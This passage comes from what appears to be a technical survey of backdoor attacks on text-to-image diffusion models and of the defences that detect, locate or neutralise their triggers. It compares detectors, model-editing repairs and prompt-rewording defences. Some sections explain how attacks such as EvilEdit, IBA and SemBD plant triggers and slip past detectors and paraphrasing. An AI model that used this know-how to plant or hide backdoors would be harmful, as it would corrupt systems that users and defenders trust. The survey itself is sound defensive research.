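*Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* reports results that fit less well. The covariance test caught only about 69% of triggered prompts for each attack, while the Frobenius test, which usually has the lower recall, caught 96.7% for VillanDiffusion and 83.7% for Rickrolling. These experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.5 instead of 1.4, and the paper introduces a new attack, so the older ones served only as comparisons. The discrepancy still suggests that T2IShield's recall depends on exactly how the backdoor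 is planted and how the detector is set up.

### Finding the trigger by halving the prompt

To find which token in a flagged prompt is the trigger, T2IShield cuts the prompt in half and checks which half still produces the attacker's picture.

Suppose the trigger is "latte" and the flagged prompt is "latte blonde man with glasses near a beach", with each word as one token. The model first generates a picture from "latte blonde man with". If this picture closely resembles the one from the full prompt, the search moves on to "latte blonde" and then to "latte" alone, which still produces the attacker's picture, so the search ends there. When the first half doesn't produce a similar picture, the software tries the second half. Finding a trigger in an eight-token prompt therefore takes three to six extra pictures.

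If neither half produces a similar picture, T2IShield classifies the prompt as a false alarm. The search therefore also double-checks the detector, and in principle it could replace it. Wang and colleagues considered the search too slow for that. It took about 39 seconds per prompt on an Nvidia RTX 3080, compared with 14 seconds to generate an ordinary picture.

Wang and colleagues tested how well two image-recognition networks, CLIP and DINOv2, judge whether two pictures are similar, using five similarity thresholds. CLIP did better at every threshold. At the best threshold, 0.85, the search reached an F1 score of 86.4% on 1,000 triggered and 1,000 harmless prompts.

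The method rests on the assumption that the half containing the trigger still yields the attacker's picture. That is reasonable for a single token that overrides the whole prompt, and Wang and colleagues set the search to look for triggers of that length. It is less reasonable in other cases:

- A cut through the middle of a two-word trigger leaves neither half with the full phrase.
- A trigger that consists of a sentence structure may not survive any cut.
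- A trigger that only changes the style may still work in half a prompt, but half the requested scene is missing, so the picture may no longer resemble the original.

In each case the search could dismiss a triggered prompt as a false alarm. It could also wrongly flag a harmless word as a trigger, such as "puppy" in "a picture of a puppy", because that word alone produces much the same image as the full prompt.

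Replacing words avoids some of these difficulties. In their work on normal diffusion dynamics, Li and colleagues replace one token at a time with words that have little meaning and measure how far the prompt's anomaly score falls. The rest of the prompt stays in place, so the method doesn't require half a prompt to reproduce the whole picture.

### Editing the model

Once T2IShield has found a trigger, it treats it as a concept to erase and edits the image generator to give the trigger the same internal representation as an empty prompt. The trigger should then no longer affect the picture. Wang and colleagues tried two editing methods that other researchers had designed to update or remove what an image generator has learned.

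*ReFACT* (2023) changes one layer of the text encoder. It was designed partly to update facts, such as which person the model draws for "the President of the United States". *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023), or UCE, changes the cross-attention weights. It calculates the new weights directly from a formula that includes terms for concepts the user wants to preserve.

Wang and colleagues tested both methods on 16 triggers, with 100 prompts for each. They measured the attack success rate and used CLIP to compare the repaired model's pictures with those from the same prompts without the trigger.

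| Model | Attack success rate | Similarity to harmless pictures | Time per edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 0.97 | 0.52 | |
| After UCE | 0.20 | 0.53 | 5 seconds |
| After ReFACT | 0.01 | 0.85 | 63 seconds |

ReFACT almost eliminated the attacker's pictures and restored pictures close to what the user had asked for. UCE also stopped most of the attacks, but the pictures it produced instead were often badly damaged. The attack success rate doesn't measure this damage, but because of it the similarity score barely rose.

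Wang and colleagues suggest that UCE struggles because triggers are often meaningless tokens, which are harder to represent in cross-attention than in the text encoder. This doesn't explain all of its failures, because UCE left the attack success rate at 100% for three triggers, and two of them were the ordinary words "coffee" and "kitty". All three came from VillanDiffusion, so the location of the backdoor may matter more than the meaning of the word.

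ReFACT's success on VillanDiffusion is more surprising, because ReFACT edits the text encoder while the backdoor is in the image network. The edited encoder probably no longer produces the embedding that activates the backdoor. If so, the backdoor is still in the image network, and combining that network with an unedited encoder could reactivate it. Another word with a similar embedding might also do so.

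The 1% success rate applies only to triggers that the defender has already located, so errors in detection or in the search reduce the protection. But the edit is permanent, so a defender who detects and locates a trigger once can disable it for all later prompts. An occasional missed detection is therefore less serious than it would be for a filter.

The edit may also remove the trigger's ordinary meaning. This hardly matters for an invented word like "mignneko", but a user who types "coffee" usually wants coffee in the picture. Wang and colleagues compared the repaired pictures with pictures generated from prompts without the trigger, so a model that could no longer draw coffee would still have scored well.

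## Detectors of planted triggers built after T2IShield

T2IShield works best when the attacker's picture replaces the whole scene the user asked for. Many backdoors only swap one object for another, add a small patch or alter the style, while the rest of the prompt works as usual. Later detectors therefore look for signs that don't depend on the attention maps becoming alike.

### A trigger that changes one object

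The usual test case is EvilEdit, an attack published in 2024. In *Fine-grained Prompt Screening*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues show a tampered model that draws a zebra when the prompt mentions a "beautiful cat". The zebra still walks among people, because the rest of the prompt describes that scene.

EvilEdit changes the cross-attention layers. These layers multiply each token's embedding, *c*, by two learned matrices to produce its key and value:

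*K* = *W*ₖ*c* and *V* = *W*ᵥ*c*

The attack rewrites the matrices so that the trigger phrase gets nearly the same keys and values as the attacker's chosen object. It needs no training or data and, according to the paper's title, plants a backdoor "in one second". The model then treats the trigger "beautiful cat" much as it would treat "zebra". The trigger's attention map highlights where the zebra appears, and the other words keep their own maps. Xu and colleagues thought these maps looked much like those of a harmless prompt.

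Most published tests confirm that T2IShield misses EvilEdit's trigger. In *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*, Zhai, Li and colleagues measured an AUC of 51.2% for the Frobenius test and 57.8% for the covariance test, where chance is 50%. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) obtained 53.6% and 50.1% in *Backdoor Sentinel*. Li and colleagues obtained 36.3% and 45.0% in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, which means that harmless prompts tended to look more suspicious than triggered ones. Xu and colleagues found a recall of 33%. They also measured an F1 of zero for T2IShield's trigger search, which looks for a single token, whereas EvilEdit's trigger is a phrase.

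### Pictures that stay too similar

Guan, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *UFID*, designed a detector for people who can only send prompts to a model and look at the results. It works as follows:

1. Software appends random phrases, such as "Iron Man" or "Kitchen Dish Washer", to copies of the user's prompt.
2. The model generates a picture from the original prompt and from each variant, typically four pictures in all.
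3. An image-recognition network converts each picture into a vector, and the software compares every pair.
4. The detector flags the prompt if the pictures are too similar overall.

An extra phrase usually changes the picture that a harmless prompt produces. If a trigger dictates the whole picture, the phrase makes little difference.

For models that take no prompt, UFID adds a little random noise to the starting noise instead of adding words. Guan and colleagues report an average AUC of nearly 100% on these models and about 90% on models that take prompts or other input. UFID's precision was within 8 percentage points of TERD's and its recall within 7, although only TERD needs the model's weights.

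Guan and colleagues also argue mathematically that harmless pictures vary more than the attacker's pictures after such a change. But they assume from the start that the attacker's pictures vary less, by a certain margin. That assumption fails for EvilEdit, because extra words can change everything around the zebra. In tests by Xu and colleagues, UFID caught only 3% of EvilEdit prompts. It caught every VillanDiffusion prompt, because that attack produces nearly the same picture each time.

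The method is also slow, and Zhai and colleagues measured 33 seconds per prompt on an Nvidia RTX 3090, compared with 7.5 for T2IShield. *BlackMirror* (2026) works with the same limited access to the model as UFID, but looks for differences between the prompt's instruction and the model's response. This seems better suited to detecting triggers that swap one object for another, because the swap leaves a visible mismatch between the prompt and the picture.

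### Words with too much influence

A defender with access to the model's internals can measure what each word contributes. NaviT2I, which Zhai and colleagues first called NaviDet, removes one token at a time and measures how much the network's activations change. Activations are the numbers that each layer passes to the next. The detector scores a prompt in four steps:

1. It makes a copy of the prompt for each token, with that token replaced by padding. It skips very common words such as "the".
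2. It runs only the first denoising step on the original and on each copy, with the same starting noise.
3. For each copy, it adds up the average change in activations across the layers and divides the total by the distance between the two text embeddings.
4. It divides the largest result by the average of the ordinary ones, leaving the top quarter out of that average.

For token *k*, the third step gives

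*V*ₖ = δ(*c*, *c*ₖ) / ‖*T*(*c*) − *T*(*c*ₖ)‖

Here *c* is the original prompt, *c*ₖ is the copy without token *k*, δ is the total change in activations, and *T* is the text encoder. The division is needed because removing an important word such as "elephant" should change the activations a lot. A token is suspicious if removing it changes them far more than expected from its effect on the embedding.

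Suppose six tokens have values of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 4.0. The average without the top two is 1.0, so the prompt scores 4.0. If the last value were 1.3, the score would be 1.3. Zhai and colleagues set the threshold at 1.2 standard deviations above the mean score of harmless prompts, so the defender needs no examples of the trigger.

They give two reasons for using only the first step. One is a theorem that, in a well-trained diffusion model, the noise estimates for two different prompts can differ by at most an amount proportional to exp(−1/(2σ²)), where σ² measures the noise still in the image. This factor falls from 0.61 at σ = 1 to about 0.0003 at σ = 0.25, so the prompt's influence fades quickly. The other is an experiment in which they switched between a triggered and a harmless prompt during generation. The final picture followed the prompt used in the early steps, even when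 the other prompt was used for more steps.

Captions from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, contain about six tokens that NaviT2I has to test. It therefore needs about seven passes through the image network, compared with 50 for T2IShield and 200 for UFID. Each check took 1.2 seconds. Longer prompts take longer to check, but even a prompt that filled all 77 token positions would take only about as long as generating one picture.

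On BadT2I, an attack that alters only part of the picture, NaviT2I's AUC was 97.0% when the trigger was an invisible character and 89.7% when it was the sentence "I like this photo." Removing one word from the sentence may leave enough of it to activate the backdoor, so no single token stands out as clearly. On EvilEdit, NaviT2I's AUC was 85.5%, far higher than T2IShield's but the lowest of its own eight results.

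The theorem applies to well-trained models, and an attacker doesn't need to keep the model well trained. In *Backdoor Sentinel*, Wang and colleagues report that a backdoor planted with DreamBooth, a technique for teaching a model a new object from a few pictures, causes only minor disturbances in the early steps and larger ones in the middle or later steps. NaviT2I's AUC on this backdoor was 65.8%.

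GrainPS, the detector in *Fine-grained Prompt Screening*, tests more directly for the change EvilEdit makes. It checks whether an object word keeps its meaning in the cross-attention layers when another word from the prompt is placed next to it. In an untampered model, "beautiful cat" and "cat" have very similar keys and values, but EvilEdit makes them very different.

The detector uses language software to find the object words in the prompt, then pairs every word with each of them. It computes the keys and values for each pair and compares them with those for the object word alone. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, averaged over all the cross-attention layers.

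Some harmless words also change an object's meaning. A motorcycle store is quite different from a store in general, for example. GrainPS therefore subtracts the similarity that BERT, a separate language model, finds between the same two phrases:

score = similarity in cross-attention − similarity in BERT

To illustrate with invented numbers, "motorcycle store" might score 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1 because the change in meaning shows up in both models, while EvilEdit's trigger might score 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6 because the change shows up only in the tampered one. Xu and colleagues counted a pair as suspicious if it scored below −0.29, a cut-off they took from the lowest scores of 1,000 harmless captions. They gave double weight to neighbouring words and flagged the prompt if any word caused too many suspicious pairs.

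On EvilEdit, GrainPS had a precision of 84.0% and a recall of 90.6%. Its F1 score was 86.9% in the main comparison but 83.6% in the tests of its components. In those tests, the score fell to 79.4% without BERT and to 73.7% when one suspicious pair was enough to flag a prompt.

The keys and values depend only on the text, so computing the score requires no denoising. The reported time of 11.8 seconds per prompt is therefore surprisingly long, only slightly less than T2IShield's 13.1 seconds in the same test. GrainPS also identifies the suspicious word during detection, so it needs no separate search.

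It is probably weak against triggers that don't attach to an object word. Xu and colleagues tested four attacks, all of which replace either the whole picture or one object. If a backdoor adds a patch without changing what any object word means, the scores may stay normal. Splitting a prompt into pairs of words would also destroy a trigger that consists of sentence structure.

### Changes from one step to the next

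T2IShield averages its attention maps over the whole generation, which hides any unusual change during it. Wang and colleagues, who also built T2IShield, corrected this in Dynamic Attention Analysis (DAA). DAA tracks attention to the marker at the end of the prompt as the image is generated, because that marker carries a summary of all the words before it.

With a harmless prompt, attention gradually moves from the end marker to the important words, so the marker's map changes faster than the average map. With a triggered prompt, the marker's map changes more slowly. The simpler version of the detector, DAA-I, measures the difference:

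DAA-I = Σⱼ [‖*M*ⱼ₊₁ − *M*ⱼ‖ − average change of the other maps]

*M*ⱼ is the end marker's map at step *j*, and the bars denote the Frobenius norm, as in T2IShield. If the marker's map changes by 0.05 in each of three steps and the other maps change by 0.03, the score is 3 × 0.02 = 0.06. If the marker's map changes by only 0.02 per step, the score is −0.03. In a plot of 5,700 harmless and 5,700 triggered prompts, most harmless prompts scored above zero and most triggered ones below.

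DAA-S, the other version, accounts for how the maps influence one another. It treats them as points in a network, with stronger links between similar maps, and uses a differential equation to model how they change together. Wang and colleagues report an average F1 score of 79.5% and an average AUC of 87.7% across five attacks.

When Li and colleagues tested the detectors in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, DAA-S did better than T2IShield's covariance test on the subtle EvilEdit backdoor (76.6% versus 45.0%) but worse on VillanDiffusion (82.0% versus 96.1%). DAA-I did slightly better than DAA-S on EvilEdit, at 79.1%, and worse on the other four attacks.

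*Backdoor Sentinel* tracks the noise estimates instead of the attention maps. Its detector computes the mean squared difference between the estimates at neighbouring steps. This difference normally changes predictably, but it can jump when a backdoor diverts the image towards the attacker's target.

The method is meant for outside auditors. The company that runs the model keeps the weights and supplies a log of the noise estimates, along with about 500 harmless examples. From these, the auditor calculates the mean, μₜ, and the standard deviation, σₜ, of the difference at each step. The limit for step *t* is

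τₜ = μₜ + *k*ₜσₜ

The multiplier *k*ₜ is 2.5 where harmless prompts vary most and rises to 6 where they vary least. Because a single step above its limit is enough to flag a prompt, a low multiplier at every step would give harmless prompts many chances to be flagged by accident. Using a high multiplier at every step would miss weak signs of a trigger in the early steps.

Wang and colleagues report that the detector needs 8.3 steps on average. That figure presumably applies to triggered prompts, because the detector has to monitor a harmless prompt for the whole period to confirm that it stays below the limit. But these steps are part of ordinary generation, so checking a harmless prompt adds almost no computation, whereas NaviT2I's passes are mostly extra computation.

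The detector's AUC was 96.7% on BadT2I with an invisible character as the trigger, 95.8% on BadT2I with a sentence as the trigger, and 80.4% on EvilEdit. It scored higher than NaviT2I on the DreamBooth backdoor (81.3% against 65.8%) because it also monitors later steps. Detection became much worse when the baseline was recorded with a different guidance scale from the user's picture, so an auditor would need a separate baseline for each scale.

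Wang and colleagues also trained a backdoor to keep neighbouring noise estimates close together. Stronger training of this kind made detection harder but also spoiled the model's pictures, with or without the trigger.

*Backdoor Sentinel* includes a repair method that doesn't need to locate the trigger. A language model expands one flagged prompt into 100 variants that keep its original wording. Another image model, which doesn't react to the trigger, generates normal pictures from these variants. The tampered model then trains on the pictures for about three minutes, only at the denoising steps where the backdoor acts. Across four attacks, this reduced the average attack success rate from 84.9% to 1.5%.

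The same experiment showed that erasing a trigger that contains an ordinary word can badly damage the pictures from harmless prompts. UCE, the faster of T2IShield's two editing methods, cut EvilEdit's success rate from 46.8% to 0.6%, but the Fréchet inception distance between the harmless prompts' pictures and a clean model's pictures rose from 36 to 112. The new repair left a success rate of 4% and a distance of 44.

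Normal Diffusion Dynamics Learning (NDDL), a detector by Li and colleagues, measures twelve properties of the attention maps, the forming image and the noise estimates at each step, such as how widely attention spreads over the tokens and how much the image changes. A small network trained on harmless prompts uses each step's measurements to predict the next step's. The detector averages the prediction errors over short windows of steps and uses the highest average as the prompt's score, so that a brief disturbance isn't averaged out over the whole run.

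NDDL's AUC was between 97.0% and 99.2% on five attacks. On BadT2I, it was 99.2% with all three sources of information, 88.8% without the noise estimates and 62.9% with the noise estimates alone. The last figure is hard to reconcile with *Backdoor Sentinel*, which reached 96.7% on BadT2I from noise estimates alone. NDDL's measurements even include the size of the change between neighbouring estimates, though it uses them differently. Detection worked best in steps 16 to 30 of 50, so NDDL cannot refuse a prompt as early as NaviT2I can.

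Its trigger search, which replaces one token at a time, recovered the complete trigger in 98.8% of cases when the trigger was one token and 89.2% when it was a sentence.

### Disturbing the attention on purpose

The detector in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, called SET, deliberately disturbs the model and measures how it responds. It multiplies the attention scores by a factor λ before the softmax converts them into weights:

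*R*(λ) = softmax(λ*S*)*V*

*S* holds the scores, *V* holds the tokens' values, and *R* is the response the layer passes on. Ordinary generation uses λ = 1. A small λ spreads attention more evenly over the tokens, and a large λ concentrates it on the highest-scoring token.

If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27 at λ = 1, 0.55 and 0.45 at λ = 0.2, and 0.999 and 0.001 at λ = 7. The size of the change in the response also depends on the tokens' values. If both tokens have the same value, changing the weights makes no difference. A backdoor can change the scores, the values or both, so a triggered prompt may respond to the scaling differently from a harmless one.

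SET uses factors of 0.2, 0.3, 7, 10 and 20 in the first five denoising steps. It records how far each response moves from the ordinary one in selected layers, which gives a long list of numbers for each prompt. A small network turns this list into a point, and is trained on 1,000 harmless prompts to place their points inside a compact sphere. The detector flags any prompt whose point falls outside the sphere.

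The sphere is useful because some backdoors make the response move more than usual and others make it move less. Li and colleagues prove that for scaling factors λ close to 1, the average movement is approximately Γ(λ − 1)², where Γ measures sensitivity to scaling. Harmless and triggered prompts must therefore have different averages if their values of Γ differ, but the theorem assumes this difference and doesn't show that a backdoor causes it. Factors such as 0.2 and 20 are also far outside the range the theorem covers, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, so the case for SET depends on its test results.

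Those results look excellent at first, with an average AUC of 95.1% over five attacks. SET reached 92.9% on a backdoor with a sentence structure as its trigger, where NaviT2I managed 54.9%. But small changes to the settings had enormous effects:

| Change to SET's standard settings | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 95.1% |
| 800 harmless training prompts instead of 1,000 | 61.8% |
| 1,200 harmless training prompts | 44.5% |
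| First three steps instead of five | 42.0% |
| First seven steps | 68.3% |
| No scaling of the self-attention layers | 33.8% |

There is no obvious reason why 200 extra harmless prompts should make the detector worse than guessing. The standard settings may suit these attacks and models unusually well. A defender facing an unknown backdoor would have no triggered prompts to tune the settings with.

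SET needs access to the model's internals and takes more computation than NaviT2I. It does six runs of five steps each, one ordinary and five scaled, for a total of 30 passes through the image network.

### Results on the same attacks

The detectors have four test attacks in common. The table gives AUC in per cent, except in the rows from Xu and colleagues, which give F1 scores. Figures are comparable only within one paper, because the papers used different prompts, tampered models and hardware. Rows marked "covariance" refer to T2IShield's covariance test.

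| Paper | Detector | Rickrolling | VillanDiffusion | BadT2I | EvilEdit | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhai and colleagues | T2IShield, covariance | 94.1 | 92.6 | 62.1 | 57.8 | 7.5 s |
| | UFID | 72.9 | 95.7 | 47.6 | 42.7 | 33.0 s |
| | NaviT2I | 99.9 | 98.9 | 97.0 | 85.5 | 1.2 s |
| Xu and colleagues (F1) | T2IShield | 87.7 | 73.7 | – | 36.0 | 13.1 s |
| | UFID | 74.1 | 98.4 | – | 5.9 | 18.7 s |
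| | GrainPS | 96.7 | 93.1 | – | 86.9 | 11.8 s |
| Wang and colleagues (*Backdoor Sentinel*) | T2IShield, covariance | – | 85.9 | 51.4 | 50.1 | 50 steps |
| | UFID | – | 98.0 | 45.2 | 49.5 | 200 steps |
| | NaviT2I | – | 100 | 95.4 | 74.8 | 7 steps |
| | Backdoor Sentinel | – | 100 | 96.7 | 80.4 | 8.3 steps |
| Li and colleagues (SET) | T2IShield, covariance | 99.9 | 96.1 | 99.8 | 45.0 | – |
| | UFID | 37.4 | 99.9 | 28.7 | 49.0 | – |
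| | NaviT2I | 99.9 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 70.8 | – |
| | DAA-S | 96.0 | 82.0 | 97.3 | 76.6 | – |
| | SET | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.9 | 83.4 | – |
| Li and colleagues (NDDL) | T2IShield | 86.1 | – | 84.6 | 85.8 | – |
| | UFID | 61.7 | – | 71.4 | 62.2 | – |
| | NaviT2I | 89.1 | – | 96.9 | 95.5 | – |
| | NDDL | 98.1 | – | 99.2 | 98.6 | – |

Across papers, UFID is dependable only against VillanDiffusion, and EvilEdit is the hardest of the four attacks for most detectors to catch. NaviT2I does well against BadT2I in every paper, even though that attack changes only part of the image.

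The papers disagree sharply on other points. Zhai and colleagues found that T2IShield's covariance test was little better than guessing on BadT2I, while the SET paper found it almost perfect. Both used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and MS-COCO captions, so differences in how the researchers planted the backdoor or set up the detector must matter a great deal. Every paper also found its own detector had the best average, which is a reason to give more weight to results from rival groups. NaviT2I has the most support from rivals, with three other groups finding an AUC above 95% on BadT2I.

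The choice of prompts may explain part of the disagreement over EvilEdit. The attack often fails, and Zhai and colleagues kept only triggered prompts that produced the attacker's object. A trigger that fails may leave little to detect, so including such prompts in a test would lower the scores. Zhai and colleagues also used captions about cats for both the triggered and the harmless prompts, whereas the SET paper compared triggered captions about cats with harmless captions on any subject, so a detector's score in that test could partly reflect the subject of the caption.

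The NDDL paper is the exception in reporting that T2IShield does well on EvilEdit, with 85.8% compared to 95.5% for NaviT2I. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the paper's AUC figures are all within about one percentage point of the corresponding accuracy figures, which is unusual because only accuracy depends on the choice of threshold. Calculating AUC from yes-or-no decisions would explain the similarity, but not why T2IShield did so well. Four other sets of results contradict the paper's EvilEdit result, so T2IShield probably does miss EvilEdit.

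As with T2IShield's Frobenius test, a detector can have a high AUC but still classify poorly because its threshold is badly placed. On EvilEdit, SET had an AUC of 83.4% but an accuracy of 65.1%, where guessing would give 50%. NaviT2I had an AUC of 85.5% and an accuracy of 71.7%. Both detectors had learned their thresholds from harmless prompts alone.

Newer image generators cause further problems for these detectors. T2IShield needs the U-Net's attention maps, so Zhai and colleagues couldn't run it on Stable Diffusion 3.5, which uses a diffusion transformer. UFID fell to 48.3% there even against Rickrolling, because small additions to a prompt changed the pictures too much. NaviT2I still reached 99.9% when Rickrolling replaced the whole picture, and 82.8% when it changed only the style. But *Backdoor Sentinel* tested detectors against BadT2I on the related Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and found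 NaviT2I no better than guessing, at 50.5%. *Backdoor Sentinel*'s own detector relies on noise estimates, which this model doesn't produce, but it reached 83.0% when adapted to use the changes in the forming image instead.

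## What rewording does to a planted trigger

A defender can also counter a planted trigger without detecting it, by using software to reword every prompt before it reaches the text encoder. The defender doesn't need the model's weights and doesn't have to know what the trigger is or whether the model has a backdoor.

Rickrolling's look-alike letters are easy to remove without changing the picture a prompt describes, for example by replacing a Cyrillic o with a Latin one. Replacing words without changing the picture is harder.

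### Changing letters and words

Chew, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, built a defence that makes small changes to a prompt in three steps:

1. It replaces non-Latin characters with the English letters they resemble, using a dictionary.
2. It translates some words or swaps them for synonyms, so "white cat" may become "white gato". A limit on the distance between word embeddings keeps the synonyms close in meaning.
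3. It deletes, inserts or swaps a few letters, so "beautiful car" may become "beautful car".

The defence was tested on Rickrolling, VillanDiffusion and an attack based on Textual Inversion, a technique for teaching a model a new object from a few pictures. The Textual Inversion attack made "beautiful car" produce Chow Chow dogs. Without the defence, the attack success rate was 99% or 100% for all six triggers. The defence reduced it to zero for Rickrolling and Textual Inversion, but only to 28% and 30% for VillanDiffusion's triggers "latte coffee" and "mignneko".

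A plot of the text embeddings suggests why the defence works. Before the Textual Inversion attack, the trigger "beautiful car" is close to phrases such as "beautiful automobile". The attack moves the trigger next to "chow chow" but doesn't move the similar phrases with it, so a small change of wording is enough to avoid the backdoor. VillanDiffusion doesn't alter the text encoder, so phrases similar to its trigger keep similar embeddings, which may be why more of its attacks succeed.

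Chew and colleagues used 3,000 harmless captions of faces to measure how much rewording harms image generation. The Fréchet inception distance improved in every case, including from 41 to 31 for Rickrolling. But this measure compares whole collections of images, so a garbled caption could still score well if it produced a realistic face.

In *Towards Invisible Backdoor Attack on Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a much larger drop in how well pictures matched harmless prompts when they let the defence change every word. The CLIP score, which measures this match, fell from 23.4 to 13.3, and a similar score from another network, BLIP, fell from 60.8 to 3.3. Changing letters can also produce a different word, such as "car" from "cat" or "pan" from "pen".

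### PEPPER: different words for a similar picture

PEPPER, which Chew and colleagues introduced in November 2025, uses a language model instead of random edits. They asked GPT-4.1 to make two changes to each prompt:

- Replace the original words with phrases that differ in meaning but look similar in a picture. For example, a latte could become a "beige beverage".
- Make the prompt slightly longer by adding small details that don't change the scene.

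In one case, rewording turned a bathroom sink with a large mirror into "a porcelain washbasin topped with a generous glass panel". The image generator then works from the new caption. Chew and colleagues borrowed the idea from attacks that use visually similar phrases to get unsafe requests past filters.

The extra details are meant to weaken any trigger that survives the rewrite. If every token got an equal share of attention, a trigger token would get a fifth of it in a 5-token prompt and a twentieth in a 20-token prompt. This is only a rough guide, because a working trigger may get far more than an equal share.

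Chew and colleagues tested short prompts, such as "a photo of" followed by the trigger, and long prompts made by adding the trigger to 100 MS-COCO captions. The table gives attack success rates, measured with CLIP, without and with PEPPER. "[V]" is an invented token.

| Attack | Trigger | Short prompts | Long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | First look-alike letter | 100% → 0% | 50% → 0% |
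| Rickrolling | Second look-alike letter | 100% → 0% | 67% → 0% |
| VillanDiffusion | latte coffee | 97% → 100% | 100% → 81% |
| VillanDiffusion | sks | 56% → 0% | 43% → 3% |
| VillanDiffusion | [V] | 100% → 10% | 50% → 17% |
| Textual Inversion | beautiful car | 100% → 0% | 30% → 0% |
| Textual Inversion | [V] | 100% → 1% | 21% → 0% |
| EvilEdit | beautiful cat | 100% → 32% | 2% → 3% |
| EvilEdit | mb pen | 100% → 1% | 0% → 1% |

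Most attacks were much weaker in long prompts even without PEPPER. EvilEdit hardly worked in them, so its long-prompt results are not evidence for or against the defence. In short prompts, PEPPER reduced the success rate of seven of the nine triggers to 10% or less.

PEPPER's clear failure was the trigger "latte coffee". In one example, PEPPER replaced it with a "creamy caramel-colored steamed milk beverage", which may still be close enough to activate the backdoor. Adding UFID, which is good at catching VillanDiffusion, cut this trigger's success rate to 9% in long prompts and zero in short ones. PEPPER also worked with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, though "latte coffee" succeeded 74% of the time in long prompts.

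PEPPER made harmless pictures differ more from the reference images. With long prompts, the Fréchet inception distance rose by 8 to 10 points, for example from 23 to 32 on the models with Rickrolling backdoors. Most increases were larger with short prompts, and on the two EvilEdit models the distance rose from 22 to 50 and from 12 to 38. Chew and colleagues attribute this mainly to changes in style, since a short prompt can describe many different pictures. That is plausible, but they didn't test it directly. Their human judges checked 200 pictures for the attacker's target, but not for what the user had requested.

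Rewording a prompt can also prevent the attacker's image without producing the one the user wanted. For example, given the prompt "a photo of sks", the language model wrote a caption about sporting rifles, probably because SKS is also the name of a rifle.

### Backdoors that respond to similar words

In one of PEPPER's examples, an EvilEdit model that draws a zebra for "beautiful cat" also draws one for "pretty neko", which uses the Japanese word for cat. Chew and colleagues compared several ways of rewording short prompts that contained another EvilEdit trigger, "mb pen":

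| Rewording | Success rate, CLIP as judge | Success rate, GPT-4o as judge | Fréchet inception distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 12 |
| Synonyms, at a replacement rate of 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 22 |
| Synonyms, at a replacement rate of 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 49 |
| Simple paraphrase by a language model | 100% | 99% | 11 |
| The 2024 defence | 63% | 32% | 85 |
| PEPPER | 1% | 0% | 38 |

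The simple paraphrase preserved image quality but did almost nothing against the backdoor. This result is weak evidence that synonyms fail in general, because the trigger "mb" has no obvious synonym and the paraphrase may have kept it. The zebra example is more direct evidence, but it is a single case.

### When the trigger is a sentence structure

Replacing words may also fail if the trigger is a pattern that the words form. Zhang and colleagues' Invisible Backdoor Attack (IBA) uses a rare sequence of parts of speech as its trigger. In their paper on DAA, Wang and colleagues contrast the harmless prompt "The child drew on big paper at table" with the triggered prompt "The child at table drew on big paper". Both contain the same words, so a filter for suspicious words cannot tell them apart. Swapping "child" for "girl" and "paper" for "canvas" would leave the structure intact.

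IBA succeeded 97.5% of the time in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The 2024 rewording defence lowered this to 35.5%, but greatly degraded image quality, as described above. With the same settings, it lowered Rickrolling's success rate to zero and VillanDiffusion's to 28%.

Reordering, adding or deleting words can switch off a structural trigger. Zhang and colleagues trained the model to behave normally after such changes, and their examples show that it does. PEPPER lengthens the prompt and often rebuilds the sentence, so it would probably stop many of these attacks. This is an inference, since none of the nine triggers in PEPPER's tests was a sentence structure. The tests also didn't include a whole-sentence trigger, such as the "I like this photo." used with BadT2I. A rewrite might drop that sentence because it adds nothing to the scene, or it might keep a close paraphrase.

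The fragility also helps IBA avoid UFID. The words that UFID adds break the trigger, so the pictures vary as they would for a harmless prompt. In one experiment, UFID caught 14.5% of triggered prompts when training included the reordered and edited sentences, and all of them when Zhang and colleagues left those sentences out. IBA's training also makes the attention maps resemble those of harmless prompts, which weakens the signal measured by T2IShield, an earlier detector from the same four researchers.

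Two papers tested several detectors on IBA. The first two columns of results come from the DAA paper and the last two from *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, by Li and colleagues.

| Detector | F1 (DAA paper) | AUC (DAA paper) | AUC (SET paper) | Accuracy (SET paper) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield, Frobenius | 0.7% | 94.1% | 40.9% | 40.1% |
| T2IShield, covariance | 0% | 81.5% | 5.5% | 49.2% |
| UFID | 0% | 65.6% | 13.7% | 50.0% |
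| DAA-I | 56.7% | 95.1% | 72.1% | 46.8% |
| DAA-S | 66.7% | 97.5% | 78.3% | 48.6% |
| NaviT2I | – | – | 54.9% | 52.1% |
| SET | – | – | 92.9% | 64.9% |

In the DAA paper, T2IShield's Frobenius scores separated triggered from harmless prompts well, but the standard cut-off classified almost every triggered prompt as harmless. DAA had an advantage in that test because Wang and colleagues had examples of four other structural triggers when they chose its settings. In the SET paper, DAA's accuracy was slightly worse than guessing. SET ranked the prompts better than the other detectors did but classified only 65% of them correctly.

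Recall can be misleading on its own. In *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, NaviT2I flagged 83% of IBA prompts, but its accuracy was only 49.5% on a test set of half harmless prompts, which implies it also flagged about 84% of the harmless ones. The tampered model drew harmless pictures badly in that experiment, so its internal activity may have been abnormal even without a trigger.

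### When the trigger is a meaning

The same paper introduces SemBD, a backdoor designed to survive paraphrasing. Its trigger is a combination of subject, action, object and setting, such as a cat chasing a butterfly in a yard. The attack uses 11 wordings of that scene to alter the keys and values in the cross-attention layers. It succeeded on all 100 new paraphrases that GPT-5 wrote, including versions with different sentence structures.

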